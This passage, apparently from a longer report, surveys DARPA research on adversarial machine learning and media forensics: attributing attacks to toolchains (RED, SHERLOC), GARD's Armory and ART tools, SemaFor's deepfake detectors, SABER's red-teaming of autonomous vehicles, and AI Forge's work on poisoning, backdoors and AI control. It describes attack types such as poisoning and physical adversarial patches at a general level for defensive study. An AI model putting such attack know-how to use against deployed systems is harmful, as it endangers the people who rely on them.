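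Asnani and colleagues distinguished model parsing from two easier tasks. A deepfake detector only decides whether an image is fake. Image attribution picks the generator from a fixed list, so it fails when the generator is not on the list. Model parsing describes a generator's design, even if the system has never seen images from that generator. This comes closer to the methods DARPA wanted, which need little prior knowledge, although a description of a generator's design is less specific than its name.

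*Where Did I Come From?* (2023) describes another way to test whether a suspected generator made an image. The method works backward through the generator to look for an input that could have produced the image. The developer does not need to have added a watermark or changed the training, but the method tests only one generator at a time.

Both approaches cover only part of a media toolchain. In DARPA's example, the attackers altered an existing video, and DARPA warned that real toolchains might include several tools, some of them used to hide the deception. *SynthForensics* gives some reason for optimism, because its results suggest that each production method leaves its own traces, which toolchain attribution depends on even though they make general detection harder.

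### Limits that remain

Later researchers kept using the name RED for the problem, whether or not DARPA funded them. In *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023), Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal wanted a method with mathematical guarantees. They treated an attacked image as a clean image that an image generator could produce, plus a combination of known attacks from a "dictionary". The algorithm adjusts both parts until their sum matches the attacked image, and the section of the dictionary that fits best indicates the type of attack.

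Each type of attack set a different limit, on the largest change to any pixel, the sum of all changes, or the sum of their squares. The method identified the type in 84% of attacks on handwritten digits but only 56% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 33% and an earlier method scored 38%. The CIFAR-10 test used only 100 images. Under certain assumptions, the algorithm is guaranteed to find the best fit, but the best fit can still be the wrong attack. If an attack is missing from the dictionary, there is no correct entry to match.

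*SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) showed that some of the difficulty would remain even with perfect algorithms. It described an attacker by what he believes about the model, what changes he can make and what he wants to achieve. For linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, it proved that different attackers can produce the same attack. Even a defender who knows two of these three facts cannot, in general, infer the third from one attack.

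A small example shows why. Suppose that an attacker wants to raise a model's score by changing two inputs by the amounts a₁ and a₂. He believes that the model gives them weights m₁ and m₂, so he expects to gain m₁a₁ + m₂a₂. The changes cost him c₁a₁² + c₂a₂², and his budget is fixed. His best attack changes the inputs in this ratio:

a₁ : a₂ = m₁/c₁ : m₂/c₂

Anna believes that the weights are 2 and 1, and both inputs are equally hard for her to change (c₁ = c₂ = 1). Ben believes that both weights are 1, but the first input is easier for him to change (c₁ = 0.5, c₂ = 1). Both have a ratio of 2:1. With budgets of 5 for Anna and 3 for Ben, both change the first input by 2 and the second by 1, so no analysis of that attack alone can tell them apart.

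SHERLOC is also the name of their method, which searches for an attacker whose best attacks match the observed ones. In tests on linear models, it reproduced the attacks almost perfectly but often inferred the wrong attacker. On a scale from 0 (no improvement on the initial guess) to 1 (full knowledge), its score for the attacker's capabilities fell from 1.00 with two inputs to 0.07 with 16, even with some extra information about those capabilities. Attacks on polynomial models, whose response to a change depends on the starting point, revealed more about the attacker. On artificial data, the method recovered the attacker's capabilities and goals almost completely. Its score for the attacker's beliefs stayed near 0.5 in a test with 12 inputs, even after 5,000 attacks.

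The inferred attackers were still useful for defense. When the attacker's beliefs were the unknown, defenses based on SHERLOC's guess achieved 89% to 100% of the improvement possible with the true answer, though that improvement was often small. DARPA wanted toolchains to support both attribution and defense. This result suggests that defense is more attainable, since a defender can prepare for an attack without knowing who made it.

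The proof covers simple models and concerns attackers more than software, so it does not show that toolchains are untraceable in general. Yao's results suggest that deep networks may give more clues. But tools pose a similar problem, because if two programs find the same best attack, no one can tell from the attack alone which one the attacker used.

Choi and colleagues criticized earlier RED methods for depending on particular families of attack and, in many cases, on images. Their own method avoids those limits, but the defender must have the original inputs as well as the attacked ones and must know the general form of the attacker's problem. The image studies concentrated on small digital changes and did not test physical attacks like a sticker on a street sign, which GARD's teams had to consider. None of these studies used one method for both adversarial examples and falsified media.

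### The toolchain database

No known public evidence shows that anyone built or used the database planned for Phase 2. DARPA's program page describes databases of toolchains only as something RED "seeks" to support. A DARPA project summary from May 2022, around when an 18-month project would have ended, still lists them as an aim.

The nearest public equivalents are two research collections: Goebel and colleagues' code and data, and Yao and colleagues' code for their study of 135 models. The researchers made the attacks in both collections themselves, with known methods and settings, so that they could check their answers. An investigator would need a database that also included attacks from real adversaries, many of them made with unknown tools, and a way to add new families of attacks as they appeared. DARPA may have built such a database without publishing it, but the published methods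 would have struggled to fill it reliably because they did worst on unfamiliar attacks.

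## Shared teams, public software and later government policy

DARPA divided RED's funding among several small university teams. Xue Lin of Northeastern University and Xiaoming Liu and Sijia Liu of Michigan State University received $1 million, according to Northeastern's *$1M DARPA Grant for Intelligent Diagnosis for Machine and Human-Centric Adversaries*. They planned to identify the toolchains behind attacks on both models and people and index them for future investigations. All three co-wrote the denoiser study by Gong and colleagues, which acknowledged RED's support. Lin wanted one system to cover both kinds of target, but that study dealt only with adversarial images.

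Herd reported in *Soheil Feizi Funded by DARPA to Develop Adversarial Counterattack Program* that Feizi, at the University of Maryland, and three researchers at Johns Hopkins University received a two-year award of $971,000. One of the Johns Hopkins researchers on this RED team, René Vidal, later co-wrote the study that matched attacks to a dictionary, though DARPA may not have funded that study.

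A third award was probably part of RED. In his CV, Lowd (2023), a computer scientist at the University of Oregon, lists $1.56 million from DARPA for "Reverse Engineering Adversarially Constructed Text", with the University of California, Irvine, as subcontractor. He does not name RED, but the title fits the program and the work began in October 2020, about when RED should have started. However, the award was about 50% larger than the other two, which were close to the $1 million limit in comparable AIE projects, and it ran until April 2024, more than twice the usual 18 months. DARPA may have extended it or funded it in some other way. The known awards for RED total about $2.0 million without Oregon's and $3.5 million with it.

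### Teams on more than one program

DARPA announced SemaFor's teams in March 2021 (DARPA, 2021). Kitware, Purdue University, SRI International and the University of California, Berkeley, each led one of the four teams that developed the detection, source attribution and characterization algorithms. Lockheed Martin's Advanced Technology Laboratories led work on a prototype system to collect the algorithms' evidence and explain it to analysts. Accenture Federal Services, Google with Carahsoft, New York University, NVIDIA, and Systems & Technology Research led five more teams that studied likely threats and designed test problems.

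Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology led a GARD team that worked on object detection in images and video. The team wanted to use spatial, temporal and semantic coherence, such as whether an object makes sense in its surroundings and from one frame to the next. This resembles SemaFor's search for contradictions, which was meant to expose fakes, but Intel's purpose was to keep a model working. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research built GARD's testing tools.

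Several organizations had roles in more than one program:

| Organization | Roles |
|---|---|
| Kitware | MediFor: image and video forensics. SemaFor: led an algorithm team. |
| SRI International | MediFor: led a $9.5 million project on automated integrity assessment. SemaFor: led an algorithm team. |
| PAR Government Systems | MediFor: helped NIST prepare test material. SemaFor: led data collection and evaluation. |
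| University of Oregon | MediFor: $807,000 subcontract from SRI. RED: probably, through the award for text attacks. |
| University of Maryland | RED: led the $971,000 project. GARD: probably, through a separate $3.1 million award. |
| Google | SemaFor: advised on threats to large internet platforms. GARD: built training material for evaluators. |

Maryland Today's *$3.1M Award Aims to Prevent Attacks on AI Security Measures* describes the larger award, led by Tom Goldstein, as DARPA money for defending models against "deception attacks". That is GARD's subject, but the Maryland entry is uncertain because the description does not include the program's name.

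The overlap was greatest between MediFor and SemaFor. Kitware's *Open Source Tools for Fighting Disinformation* describes eight years of continuous work, starting with images and video under MediFor and expanding to text and audio under SemaFor. RED drew on people from both adversarial machine learning and media forensics. Lowd, for example, had worked on attacks against text classifiers and on MediFor.

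Sijia Liu was also affiliated with the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which gave Gong and colleagues computing time, but neither link makes IBM a RED performer.

It is less clear whether researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and the company Mayachitra worked under RED. Their study, by Goebel and colleagues, cites the RED call but acknowledges no funding from it. Lakshmanan Nataraj and B. S. Manjunath, who both worked on the study, had used co-occurrence matrices in 2019 to detect GAN images. They and their colleagues then applied the same technique to adversarial examples, as RED's designers hoped researchers would do.

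### Who tested whom

DARPA kept testing separate from development in all three larger programs. It used NIST, which had no detector of its own to promote, to run the tests for MediFor. GARD's call for proposals barred anyone from doing both testing and development. DARPA gave SemaFor's large regular evaluations to PAR, which did not lead any of the algorithm teams. Aptima, whose staff later summarized the results, does not appear in the 2021 announcement, so it may have been a subcontractor or joined later.

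SemaFor also separated the people who made the test problems from those who solved them. NVIDIA, for example, supplied algorithms for generating media. This separation matters because a team that makes its own fakes may unintentionally choose ones its detector can catch.

GARD's researchers published its testbed, which raised the risk that a team would tune its defense to a test it had already seen. Separate evaluators keep a team from grading its own work, but they do not prevent this tuning. Bruce Draper, GARD's manager, thought openness was worth the risk. He compared GARD to cryptography, where methods improve because anyone may try to break them.

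### What GARD released

DARPA (2021) announced the public release of GARD's tools on 21 December 2021. The main one was Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers can run a defense against known attacks in set scenarios, then change the scenario and repeat the test. MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios, and Armory takes most of its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART).

ART is a Python library for attacking and defending models. It covers four kinds of attack: evasion, which uses adversarial examples; poisoning; extraction, in which an attacker copies a model by querying it; and inference, in which an attacker learns about a model's training data. ART existed before GARD. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA’s New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* describes it as an IBM library that GARD "made better", in Draper's words. GARD's researchers added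 datasets and evaluation methods.

A library like this gives defenders the realistic attacks they need for testing, but attackers can use it too. Goebel and colleagues listed ART as one of four public sources of code for the attacks they studied. One DARPA program was therefore improving a tool that could form part of the toolchains another was trying to identify.

Researchers use the APRICOT dataset (Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText) to test object detectors against physical patches, such as a printed pattern that makes a detector miss or mislabel an object. Results with real patches are hard to reproduce because they depend on where the patch is and how the camera captures it. A shared dataset lets different teams test against the same examples.

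Google Research contributed a set of deliberately flawed defenses, which DARPA called "test dummies". Each uses a common idea that fails when properly tested. Researchers practice finding the flaws before they evaluate their own work, where they may be less inclined to look for them.

DARPA requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal year 2024 and nothing for 2025. In its announcements, DARPA names no organization responsible for Armory or APRICOT after that. Their upkeep in 2026 depends on their makers and users. ART is in a better position because it never depended on GARD alone.

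### What SemaFor released

SemaFor's main public output is a catalog of "analytics", the program's term for individual detection and analysis tools. DARPA's *Deepfake Defense Tech Ready for Commercialization, Transition* (14 March 2024) announced the catalog during SemaFor's final phase. DARPA said that MediFor and SemaFor had produced "hundreds of analytics and methods" and that it would add more tools to the catalog as they matured.

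DARPA's public *Analytic Catalog* (2024) is much smaller, with 17 entries. Four of them are versions of one Purdue audio detector that differ in how they divide a recording, and the code for all four is still marked "to be published soon". DARPA last updated the catalog on 19 March 2024, five days after the announcement, so it is better understood as a record of SemaFor's work than as a maintained product.

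The listed tools are also old. One image detector was trained on the output of ProGAN, an early image generator, and a text detector covers models up to GPT-3.5. A detector for pasted-in image regions began in the earlier MediFor program and uses weights from December 2020. The design of a deepfake video detector, which looks for distortions around a swapped face, also comes from MediFor. These tools may still help with old material, but they may not work on media from current generators.

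One entry uses a simple method of source attribution. News websites compress their images differently, so the tool uses the compression settings to match an article to one of 30 news organizations. It assumes that the article comes from one of them. If a forger with his own website copied the NewsWire story, the tool would still name a real news organization, possibly NewsWire itself. A result that matches the byline therefore doesn't show that the story is genuine, though a mismatch is useful evidence.

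Other entries come close to RED's task of toolchain attribution. An image tool identifies which type of generator made a picture, and two audio tools each check a recording for traces of one voice generator. All three cover a single step in a toolchain and do not recover the settings or any later editing.

DARPA launched the AI Forensics Open Research Challenge Evaluations (AI FORCE) in the same month as the catalog. In a series of short public competitions, entrants build models that distinguish fully AI-generated images from authentic ones, which may include some edited without AI. The task is much narrower than SemaFor's because an entrant can do well by finding a generator's statistical traces, without having to compare an image with a story's text or judge why someone made the image.

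### What came out of RED

DARPA lists no public software on its RED page, but the research teams published their own code. *TCAB* (2022), a large dataset of attacks on text, probably came from Oregon's project. It contains more than 1.5 million successful attacks, made with 12 methods against three text classifiers that its creators had trained on six datasets. People checked samples to see whether the altered text kept its original meaning for the task. This check is necessary because changing "good" to "bad" in a review will change a classifier's answer without deceiving it.

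TCAB acknowledges a DARPA agreement and the University of Oregon's computing center. Its purpose also matches RED's, since researchers can use it to train systems that identify which method produced an attack, and can add new methods. It is the largest known public collection of attacks linked to DARPA's work on identifying attack methods.

TCAB's labels identify attack methods more reliably than the software used to run them. Two public toolkits, TextAttack and OpenAttack, both include an attack called TextBugger, and TCAB counts the two versions as one attack. That makes sense for studying methods, but someone investigating an attacker's toolchain would want to know which toolkit the attacker had used.

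### Handing the work over

Reports that GARD's tools went to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) are based on a statement by Matt Turek, by then deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD. In March 2024, DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* quoted him saying that "some of those tools and capabilities have been provided to CDAO". CDAO, which the Pentagon set up in 2022, helps the rest of the department adopt AI and could adapt the tools for military use.

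Turek's statement is good evidence that a transfer took place, but he did not identify the tools or say that anyone was using them to protect a working system. He also called GARD's defenses "state-of-the-art" without giving any scores. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, separately describes Armory and ART as available to researchers, which is also better evidence of access than of use.

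SemaFor's handover is better documented. The program ended in September 2024, and DARPA's *Furthering deepfake defenses* (2025) announced an agreement with the Digital Safety Research Institute (DSRI) on 5 March 2025. DSRI, part of the nonprofit safety research organization UL Research Institutes, agreed to manage AI FORCE, announce the results and award research grants at academic conferences.

DARPA presented this as an extension of SemaFor, but DSRI's specific duties in the announcement concern the competition and do not include updating the catalog. DARPA said it was transferring other SemaFor technology to government agencies and helping companies commercialize it, without naming any recipients.

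### SABER

On 12 March 2025, a week after the DSRI announcement, DARPA called for proposals for a program to attack military AI under realistic conditions. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) argued that most earlier research gave attackers unrealistic advantages, often assuming that they could control a model's input exactly and had a copy of its weights. The results therefore suggested an upper limit on what an attack could achieve, rather than how well it would work against a moving vehicle in rain or glare.

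SABER's answer is a red team, a group that plays the enemy in a test. DARPA pays companies and universities to develop attacks and combine them into a toolkit. A government team then uses the toolkit in two exercises:

1. In the first, it tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination.
2. In the second, it tries to stop autonomous helicopter-style drones from completing missions such as reconnaissance.

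Each exercise lasts nine months and has four experiments. The first uses existing tools to set a baseline, and the other three measure how much the new tools add. The red team receives no passwords or model weights in advance. It may put printed patches in the vehicle's path, break into the computers that store training data, or interfere with sensors. Its attacks must target the AI, so taking direct control of the steering does not count.

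GARD's teams measured how much accuracy a defense restored, while SABER measures how effective, cheap and fast the red team's attacks are. DARPA told bidders in its *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) that it was "not interested in defense", although the red team would share its findings with the teams whose systems it attacked. DARPA also limited the exercises to models that interpret data, such as object detectors, and excluded generative models.

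The Information Innovation Office ran both SABER and GARD, and the programs share problems. SABER's red team has to make patches that work from different angles and in changing light, the difficulty APRICOT was meant to help researchers study. But DARPA does not name GARD when it discusses earlier research in the background section of the SABER call. After GARD's tools were released, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a related program would address military needs more specifically, but did not name it. SABER fits that description, but so might another program, and the SABER call came more than three years after the tools were released.

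### The AI Action Plan and AI Forge

The White House published America's AI Action Plan in July 2025. It recommended that DARPA lead a program "to advance AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness", together with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. The recommendation does not mention GARD, which had given DARPA relevant experience.

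The plan also covers deepfakes as evidence in court. It recommends that NIST consider turning its Guardians of Forensic Evidence project, which evaluates deepfake detectors, into a formal guideline with a voluntary benchmark. NIST brought experience from DARPA's work because it had run MediFor's tests, but the recommendation does not credit MediFor or SemaFor.

AI Forge, by contrast, follows directly from the plan. DARPA's *AI Forge* quotes the recommendation, and DARPA organized the program around the same three areas: AI interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. DARPA, NSF and CAISI chose the research challenges after a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and officials from more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA credits the plan and conversations with the people who wrote it, but does not credit any earlier DARPA program.

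University teams are to do the research using computing power and models from the companies. NSF said a nonprofit would administer the forum that funds and manages their projects, with a launch planned for summer 2026. The partners intend to revise the challenges every six months, whereas GARD's teams worked toward numerical goals that DARPA had set in advance for a four-year period.

The table compares AI Forge's five robustness challenges with GARD.

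| AI Forge challenge | Aim | Closest part of GARD |
|---|---|---|
| Compromised training data | Limit the harm from poisoning when no one can check all the data | ART's tools for poisoning attacks |
| Adaptive adversaries | Defend a system while an attacker probes it and learns from the responses | Black-box attackers, who could query a model |
| Multi-agent systems | Keep a group of AI agents working when an attacker controls some of them | None |
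| Continual learning | Let a model learn from new data without letting an attacker corrupt it | GARD's origins in the Lifelong Learning Machines program |
| Credible benchmarks | Produce test results that officials can use to approve or reject a system | Armory and GARD's scores |

The second challenge addresses a major limit of GARD's tests, which relied on published attacks. AI Forge's researchers are to prepare for attackers that change their methods during an attack, including AI systems that make thousands of attempts per second. DARPA wants defenses that make attacks require more resources while keeping the system usable, but it does not expect a defense to stop every attack.

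DARPA's account of how much data an attacker must poison has also changed. When Lin explained RED, she described an attacker who replaces as little as 5% or 10% of the training data. In AI Forge, DARPA warns that a small, fixed number of files may be enough, however large the dataset. DARPA therefore now wants models that tolerate some bad data and tests that can detect a backdoor without identifying the files that caused it.

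The benchmark challenge is closest to GARD's original aims. DARPA criticized weak testing in 2019 and again in 2021, and in 2026 it still wanted common measures of performance under adaptive attack. Armory made evaluations easier to repeat, but AI Forge sets the higher standard that an official should be able to rely on the results when deciding whether to deploy a system in combat.

None of the five challenges includes toolchain attribution or the detection of falsified media. The closest match to RED is the part of the work on adaptive adversaries in which researchers are to model what an attacker might know, want and do. RED's researchers tried to infer similar facts from a finished attack, whereas the purpose in AI Forge is to choose a response during one.
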